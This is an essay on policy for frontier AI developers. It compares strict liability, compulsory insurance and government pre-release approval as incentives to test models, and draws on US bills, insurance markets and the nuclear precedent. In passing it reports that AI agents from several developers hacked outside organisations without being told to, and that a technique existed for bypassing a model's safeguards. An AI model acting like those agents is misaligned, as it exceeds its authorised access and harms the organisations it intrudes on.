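US law is less settled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one, but that may be changing. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead in one of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

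The question became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents from several developers hacked outside organisations. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. It also reports that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or how the developer and the user should share the blame. Criminal prosecution is difficult too. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors under the main federal hacking law must prove intentional unauthorised access, and nobody at these companies told the agents to break in. One lawyer Johnson interviewed thought this defence would weaken with each new incident, since developers now know what their agents can do.

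Most liability proposals from members of Congress are not strict in Weil's sense. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is probably the most developed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue in federal court within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. A deployer could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or out of the court's reach. The bill is stricter on some claims than on others. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a provision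 based on "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is the language of negligence.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would expressly add strict liability to negligence and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By contrast, the bill that Hawley announced in autumn 2026 would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the civil part of this bill may add little to what victims can already claim. Its criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents would be the larger change. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, names it as the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Senator Chris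 Murphy as co-sponsor. (LaCasse described the bill as planned on 2 October, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, had reported the day before that the senators had introduced it.)

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further than Hawley and recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious injury or death. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The market protects third parties least, because they can't take their business elsewhere. Congress may return to the subject soon, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and are preparing bills that cover company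 liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

### Objections and replies

Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that liability helps, but think it should fill the gaps until proper regulation arrives and support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would choose regulation. Their reasons include the problem of very large harms, which near-miss awards are meant to solve, and several others that those awards don't address.

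Causation is probably the most serious of these. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to connect the harm to the developer. Weil's view that AI harms will usually be traceable is plausible for an agent that breaks into a company and leaves logs behind. It is much less plausible for fraud or gradual damage to public debate, and Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with political disinformation or election interference.

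They also worry that tort law develops too slowly, since judges can make new rules only when cases reach them and most cases settle first. Weil replies that legislatures can set the rules in advance, and that developers respond to the liability they expect before any court rules. Weil would also have legislatures require liability insurance, so that insurers, who are more cautious, have a say in developers' decisions. These replies are reasonable, but they make the proposal depend on new legislation, much as regulation does.

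Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can deter developers from releasing models whose benefits to society exceed their harm. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people $300 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, and cause $200 million of expected harm even after sensible testing. Society would gain $200 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $100 million, so it wouldn't release the model. A court applying negligence can take the wider benefits into account. Weil would keep strict liability and pay developers for those benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In principle that gives developers better incentives regarding both harms and benefits, but a government would have to identify the right models and pay enough, and a developer would be unwise to count on such payments.

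Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find may help someone sue them. That is a serious problem for a policy meant to increase testing. Pure strict liability should reduce it, since the victim doesn't need to show what the developer knew. Near-miss awards could bring it back, because the developer's own test results would be the obvious evidence for a higher estimate of catastrophic risk. The companion bill, by contrast, makes missing test records count against the developer. That would deter a company from destroying records or skipping the usual tests, but probably not from avoiding unusual research that might reveal a serious risk.

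Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is too early to rely on tort law at all, because norms around AI are still forming and judges without technical expertise could shape its development in ways nobody intended. He also worries that small developers would struggle to keep track of dozens of differing state rules. Weil answers that strict liability has no compliance rules to track, since the developer pays for the harm it causes in any state.

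That deals with the cost of compliance, but a small developer could still face a lawsuit in any state, and one large judgment could put it out of business. The first Future of Life Institute bill protects small firms more directly, because its compute threshold exempts nearly all of them. The exemption is safe only as long as models below the threshold can't do catastrophic harm, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing.

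### How close strict liability comes to a respin

Strict liability does best on the first of the six features because it puts the cost on the company that chose to release the model, especially under a rule like the first Future of Life Institute bill, which exempts deployers. Damages also rise with the harm to other people, unlike the cost of a respin.

Strict liability mostly lacks the respin's other features. A respin follows from the fault itself, whereas a developer pays damages only if the fault hurts someone and that person identifies the developer, sues and wins. Payment may take years, and the developer may not have enough money by then. A developer can predict compensation for common kinds of injury fairly well, but not a near-miss award that changes tenfold with a jury's estimate. Both model bills would stop frontier developers from shifting their liability to other companies by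 contract, though an insurer could still cover part of the cost.

If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay damages, and would pay them five years later, the damages must reach about $2 billion to matter as much to it as a $100 million respin. That is about the size of the award in Weil's clinical trial and twice the property-damage threshold in the first model bill. Most AI accidents will do far less harm, so strict liability would lead to little extra testing for most releases unless victims won much more often or much sooner.

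## Compulsory insurance for AI developers

If damages are unlikely and years away, strict liability gives a developer little reason to test. Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay part of that cost before release, as a premium. The law would forbid a developer to release a frontier model without cover for the harm the model might do to others. An insurer would inspect the developer's testing, charge more if the testing was weak, and refuse cover if it was bad enough.

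Insurance can also make things worse. A developer has less reason to prevent harm once someone else will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to limit its own losses outweigh this effect. Besides adjusting the premium, an insurer can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, set safety conditions, monitor whether the policyholder keeps them, and refuse claims if it doesn't. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.)

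### What the premium has to depend on

The developer in the earlier testing model expects a faulty release to lead to $1 billion in damages only one time in ten, five years later. If the developer had to buy full cover, the insurer would collect the premium at once and earn 5% a year on it until a claim arrived. The expected cost of a faulty release to the insurer would therefore be about $78 million in today's money, compared with about $50 million for the uninsured developer. The table ignores the insurer's expenses and profit.

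| | Testing | Chance of a fault that remains | Premium needed to cover claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $16 million | 40% | none |
| Full cover, flat premium | none | 90% | $71 million |
| Full cover, premium reflects half the effect of testing | $11 million | 51% | $40 million |
| Full cover, premium reflects the whole effect | $25 million | 26% | $20 million |

With a flat premium, the developer pays the same whether or not it tests, so it stops testing. An insurer that expected the old 40% fault rate would have charged $31 million, and it now faces $71 million in claims. The insurer will raise the next premium, but that won't bring the testing back, because a careful developer would pay the higher premium too.

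If the premium falls by as much as testing lowers the expected claims, the developer spends $25 million on testing, $9 million more than it would without insurance. It spends more because it can no longer discount a payment that is five years away. The increase would be larger for a developer too poor to pay $1 billion, because the premium would also reflect harm beyond its assets.

In this example, if the premium reflects only half the effect of testing, as it might when the insurer relies on a questionnaire, the developer tests less than it would without insurance. The premium has to reflect nearly two-thirds of the effect before insurance increases testing. Even perfect pricing leaves spending on testing far below the $76 million that certain and immediate damages would produce, because the insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay and nine faults in ten lead to no claim.

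### Trout's proposal

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special liability rule, with compulsory insurance, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the technical failure involved, the type of threat or the people and infrastructure affected. Liability would be strict and capped. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies.

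Even without the cap, bankruptcy limits what developers can pay. If the cap is well above a developer's assets and the developer has to insure up to it, the developer is financially responsible for more harm than it is now. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. Trout also doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only reduce AI development.

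Trout wants the cover to be compulsory partly because the most successful developers probably underestimate the risks the most. A premium would replace their own estimate with the insurer's. If cover were voluntary, the riskiest developers would be the keenest to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.

In a later article, Trout makes a more specific proposal that would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, for named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would probably share its parent's optimism. Trout contrasts this with a mandate covering many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million and many exclusions. Under that mandate, insurers would compete for market share and put little effort into studying the risk, while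 the largest developers would insure themselves.

Nobody sells the policy Trout wants to require. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the mandate would amount to a ban on release. To avoid this, Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers fail to agree.

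American rules for space launches avoid an accidental ban in a simpler way. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains that a launch company must insure against third-party claims up to the largest loss that regulators think probable. The required cover is capped at $500 million, or at the most that the world market offers at reasonable cost if that is less. The government may pay up to $1.5 billion of claims beyond the required cover, adjusted for inflation since 1988, and the company is responsible for the rest. A similar rule for AI could start now, but at first it would require only as much cover as insurers are already willing to sell.

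### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main evidence comes from American nuclear power. Utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The table shows the current layers of coverage for a large commercial reactor, based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

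| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

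The first two layers come to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations caps an owner's payments for an accident at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the whole second layer could take more than six years. The Commission can suspend or revoke the licence of an owner whose cover is inadequate. It also lets owners use their own resources instead of a policy if they can prove they have enough. Trout would forbid something close to this for AI.

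What owners pay depends little on how safely they run their own plants, so it gives them little reason to be careful. The average site premium was about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. After an accident, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share of the second layer as every other owner, which gives owners a good reason to monitor each other.

Any effect on safety would therefore have to come mainly from inspections. American Nuclear Insurers inspects the sites and can add a surcharge based on an engineering rating. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the Commission's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The mutual that insures the plants' own property requires its members to belong to the Institute. When one utility ignored warnings, the Institute took them to the utility's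 board and to the Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected about one case of serious core damage every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little loss data, although the 1981 study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may already have pushed premiums up.

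The agreement between an insurer's ratings and the regulator's is weaker evidence that insurers made reactors safer, because the ratings could agree simply by describing the same plants. Federal regulation, pressure from other utilities and fear of another Three Mile Island also encouraged safety over the same period. The evidence on compensation is clearer. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area around Three Mile Island, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available.

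### What insurers sell in 2026

General insurers are preparing to stop covering AI, while a few specialists have begun to sell small policies for it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions. Citing The Information, it adds that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over an accusation alone.

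*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three standard exclusions that most filings use, which became available in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a general liability policy. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage covered by a policy's product liability section. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

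*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, says that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents currently sits in older policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. Under this "silent" cover, as with the flat premium in the example, a careless user of AI pays no more than a careful one. Excluding AI from a policy removes that moral hazard, because the business then bears its own losses, but it also leaves insurers with no reason to check what the business is doing.

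The specialists come closer to the mechanism a mandate would need. Munich Re pays out if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. AIUC requires customers to be certified against its own safety standard, with quarterly tests by outside evaluators. But AIUC's coverage limit is $50 million per customer, and another specialist, Armilla, has a limit of $25 million.

Frontier developers need far more than that. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, discloses that insurance did not pay for the whole settlement. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits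 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but it matches the view of Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said in 2025 that the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model providers.

### Paying for losses that insurers can't cover

Capacity is low partly because AI losses could arrive all at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at the same time. A policy that covers only the developer reduces this problem because the insurer can cap its total payment, but the insurer still has very few customers to spread the risk across.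 At an annual premium of 8% of the limit, one full payout would equal 12.5 years of that developer's premiums.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes dealing with this in three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against extreme losses. The second nuclear layer, by contrast, pays only after a very large accident. Sharing routine losses could weaken the incentive to test, because a developer with frequent small failures would pass part of the bill to its competitors. To prevent that, each developer's contributions would have to depend on its own loss record.

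CSIS proposes that private insurance pay first, the industry pool next and the government last. It borrows rough figures from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues of about $500 million for private cover and the low tens of billions for the pool. Congress would prepare the federal layer in advance but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. The law would define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS mainly wants to make cover available so that businesses adopt AI faster, and it does not propose a general duty to insure. It also recommends licensed private verifiers for AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, funded the work.

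A pool of this size would be much harder on AI developers than the nuclear one is on utilities. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would owe up to $4 billion each, against $158 million per reactor. Sharing such a large liability might encourage them to watch each other's testing closely, but it would also make each of them more likely to default when the money was needed.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version in which investors place money in a special company and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. The return would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of the developer's safety practices, giving the developer a continuing reason to improve them.

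The proposal assumes a 2% expected loss each year and a return of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, a useful addition to the private market but small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. It is also hard to choose what should trigger a payout. Waiting for a court ruling is slow, while a payout triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, may not match the actual damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that no suitable AI metric exists yet. Paying out when industry-wide losses pass a threshold avoids disputes over whose model was responsible, but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

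Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that no private investor will take. The government would charge developers fees based on their risk and return the money to the industry for safety research. This could address harms that Weil's near-miss awards would miss, because developers would pay even without a near miss. But the government would need to estimate the risk well enough to set a fee, and it has even less experience of losses than private insurers do.

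### Whether insurers can recognise good testing

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but AI has few, and they vary enormously in size. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false answer with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Waiting for more data may not help much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so losses from last year's models may be a poor guide to the next release.

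They suggest that insurers use performance tests and attempts to make the model misbehave in place of loss records. This would give developers a direct financial reason to test, as long as the results predict real losses. Insurers would find this approach hardest to use for the most capable models. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't judge frontier models because access is restricted and models already score near the maximum on benchmarks.

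Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose preparing for disasters that have never happened by having insurers estimate their losses from imaginary ones. Insurers already do this under the federal terrorism insurance programme, using an attack scenario that the Treasury writes each year. The 2026 scenario combines a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Running the whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap. It would help insurers decide how much money to hold, but it assumes that the disaster happens. To reward testing, an insurer also needs to know how likely the disaster is and how much a given test lowers that chance.

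Cyber insurance is probably the best guide to how well insurers would do this, since it also covers fast-changing software risks. Trout points out that insurers have priced it well overall. In 2017, the year of the very costly NotPetya attack, they paid about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, but have since returned to earlier levels.

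Insurers could have that record while doing little for security. An insurer can make money by charging according to a customer's size and industry, even if it can't tell which of two similar customers has better defences. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study both Trout and CSIS discuss, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The insurers also paid customers' ransoms, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. In the numerical example, the equivalent is a premium that reflects too little of the effect of testing, which could lead developers to test less than they would without insurance.

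Trout replies that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't price them. Some cyber insurers, for example, won't cover a company without multi-factor authentication. Crude prices could also discourage developers from deploying risky models as widely, even if they didn't improve testing. Both points are fair, but requiring a precaution helps only if somebody knows that it works, and that knowledge is scarce for frontier models. A single insurer with a handful of large customers could study each one far more closely than cyber insurers study theirs, which is the best argument for Trout's narrow mandate.

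Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated, and that a market for AI insurance will develop as the one for cyber insurance did. They may be right that cover will become available. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and if AI insurance follows it closely, insurers will sell policies without looking closely at developers' testing.

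### A premium compared with a respin

Unlike with damages, a developer that wants to release a model is almost certain to pay a compulsory premium, and pays it before release. The developer also knows the amount, so it can decide whether the release is worth it. An annual policy would lose part of this advantage, because a developer may release many models in a year. To avoid this, the insurer would have to review each important release and be able to change the price or withdraw cover.

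Compulsory insurance differs from a chip respin in two ways. First, the developer pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, whether or not the model has a fault, so a developer that is good at impressing inspectors may pay less than one with a safer model. Second, insurance passes losses on to the insurer. After release, the developer bears only its deductible, any losses above the policy limit and higher premiums later, so most of the pressure to test has to come from the discount it earns by testing well.

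That discount would have to be large to match the chip designer's incentive to test. In the testing model, the designer's $30 million of testing lowers the expected cost of a respin by $70 million, so an insurer would have to cut its premium by $70 million for the same testing. On $2 billion of cover, at the rates Trout heard from insurers, that would be a discount of 35% to 58%. At those rates, the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has would cost only $18 million to $30 million a year, so even waiving the whole premium would save less than half of the $70 million.

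## Government approval before release

Under liability and insurance, the developer pays damages or premiums, whereas an approval requirement delays its sales. The developer earns nothing from a model while it waits for approval, just as a chipmaker earns nothing from a chip while it is being respun.

### Four strengths of rule

Governments can take part in a release in four main ways, which differ most in what happens if a model does badly or the examiner runs out of time.

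| Rule | If the model does badly | If the examiner misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the developer reports its tests and safeguards | The developer can still release it | There is no examiner to wait for |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | The developer can still release it, but the result may reach customers or a court | The developer can release it |
| Power to block | The authority can stop the release, and the developer can usually appeal | The developer can release it, unless the law gives the authority more time |
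| Ban until approved | The developer has to fix the model and apply again | The developer has to keep waiting |

American drug law contains both of the stronger rules, a power to block for trials and a ban until approval for sales. A company that wants to try a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval and must keep waiting if the agency misses its target date. When examiners are overworked, some dangerous products get through under a power to block, while safe ones are delayed under a ban.

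### What a failed review costs

In the testing model from earlier sections, C is what a fault costs the developer. Under a gate that can stop a release, it becomes

C = days of delay × value of each day × chance that the examiner finds the fault

Each day of delay costs the developer the extra profit the new model would have earned compared with the old one, which stays on sale during the review. Suppose that is $2 million a day, and that a failed review delays the release by 100 days for repairs and a second examination. If the examiner finds half of all serious faults, C is half of $200 million, or $100 million. This equals the cost of the respin in the earlier example, so the developer spends the same $30 million on testing.

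Unlike a fine, required approval also stops some faulty models directly. With $30 million of testing, 20% of models still have a serious fault when they reach the examiner, who catches half of the faulty ones. The table assumes that the developer then repairs the fault properly.

| Examiner | Cost of a fault | Testing | Faulty at review | Faulty at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half of faults | $100 million | $30 million | 20% | 10% |
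| Finds half, but also fails a fifth of sound models | $60 million | $20 million | 33% | 17% |
| Finds half, but finishes only half of reviews before a deadline that lets models through | $50 million | $16 million | 40% | 30% |
| Finds a tenth of faults | $20 million | none | 90% | 81% |

The last examiner is too weak to change the developer's behaviour, because with these numbers an examiner has to find at least 11% of faults before the first dollar of testing pays for itself. The examiner who fails sound models reduces the developer's gain from getting the model right, because the developer may have to wait anyway.

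If every model has to join a 30-day queue before its review, the queue costs the developer $60 million per release, whether or not the model is faulty, so it acts like the flat release fee discussed earlier. For a developer facing the best examiner in the table, the queue raises the value a model must have to be worth releasing from $50 million to $110 million. The developer doesn't test the models it releases any more than before.

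The exception is when testing would itself delay the release. In the earlier example, the sales lost to that delay cut spending on testing from $30 million to $16 million. Tests that fit within a compulsory approval queue add no further delay, so spending could rise back towards $30 million. This works only if the developer can fix the problems it finds without going to the back of the queue.

### Amodei's case for a power to block

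Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent AI developer to have asked for a government check on models before release. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The essay proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which qualified outsiders would test the most capable models and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

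Amodei had previously supported only disclosure rules. The argument for waiting was that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 Amodei thought that models' ability to find software vulnerabilities had ended the case for waiting on cybersecurity, and that the same might soon be true of biological risks.

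The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* from Anthropic (2026) would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review that assessment and publish its conclusions.

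A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use. It could block releases, but a developer that satisfied the rules would not need permission for each one. A developer that rushed its evaluator would risk a penalty, whereas under a simple deadline it could benefit from the evaluator being slow.

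Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. One would make it sue in court instead of imposing remedies itself, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers. Another would forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. That second restriction could leave the agency nearly powerless if the evaluator were lenient, because when the developer and the evaluator both called a model safe, the agency could block it only by showing that the evaluation was inadequate.

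In October, Anthropic was lobbying for a bill based on the framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which cites Politico, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The evaluator would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay it as long as the payment didn't affect its independence. The threshold is consistent with the framework, which had recommended California's existing definition of catastrophic risk. But it would give developers no new reason to look for faults that do serious but smaller harm, such as helping fraudsters or giving dangerous medical advice.

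By November, Amodei wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that the government could stop a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without safety and security to match. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power used for research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer.

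That preference makes sense under the testing model, because a cap on computing power burdens careful and careless developers equally, while a threshold that good safeguards can satisfy burdens careless developers more. Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train. The powers would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which an approval requirement that applied only to public release would miss. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given capability, whether or not they release it.

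Scholars who study drug approval are more cautious about copying it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define when other companies keep modifying and building on a model, and because nobody can list all the harms to test for. A drug regulator knows which pill it is approving and roughly which illness and side effects to measure. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with milder rules to remove some of these difficulties.

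### Rules already in force

Most existing law on frontier models requires developers to disclose information, but not to get approval before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on a new model's risks when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine developers for breaking these rules, but it doesn't examine models before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

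New York and Illinois have followed with their own transparency laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and reports on new models, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. None of these duties delays a release when a model tests badly. They require a developer to record what it knew, which could cost it money if a victim later sues.

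The federal government has relied on developers to cooperate. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which centres on a voluntary 30-day review, according to Digital Applied (2026). The review may help a developer that wants a second opinion, but it puts no pressure on others, because a developer that expects to do badly can decline to take part.

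The EU AI Act requires some AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before they go on the market. This applies only to systems for uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and for most of these uses the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body must be involved for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

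Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU's AI Act and do not need a conformity assessment. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission before release, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave) and reduce serious risks. They don't ordinarily have to wait for the Commission's approval, but it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release.

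### Bills in Congress

A bill under discussion in the US Senate would go further by letting the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. These details come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which summarises Reuters' account of talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

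Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a possible power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That power alone would be closer to a notice requirement than to approval, since a developer could presumably keep selling its model while it gathered the paperwork. The negotiators had not settled how strong the government's power would be or who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

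The talks had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Parekh expects comprehensive AI legislation from Senate Democrats in the new Congress, although it would still need the president's signature.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have been pushing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took the tests and did badly could still deploy its model, so the pressure would come from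 the government knowing about the fault.

### A block without an approval law

The US government can already take a frontier model off the market without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order on voluntary reviews, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that access would return from the next day.

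This penalty resembled a respin much more than a lawsuit does. It fell on the developer, took effect the same day and cost the company more than two weeks of sales from its newest models. It is less clear that such a penalty rewards testing. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reason, and that it understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the technique exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without the technique.

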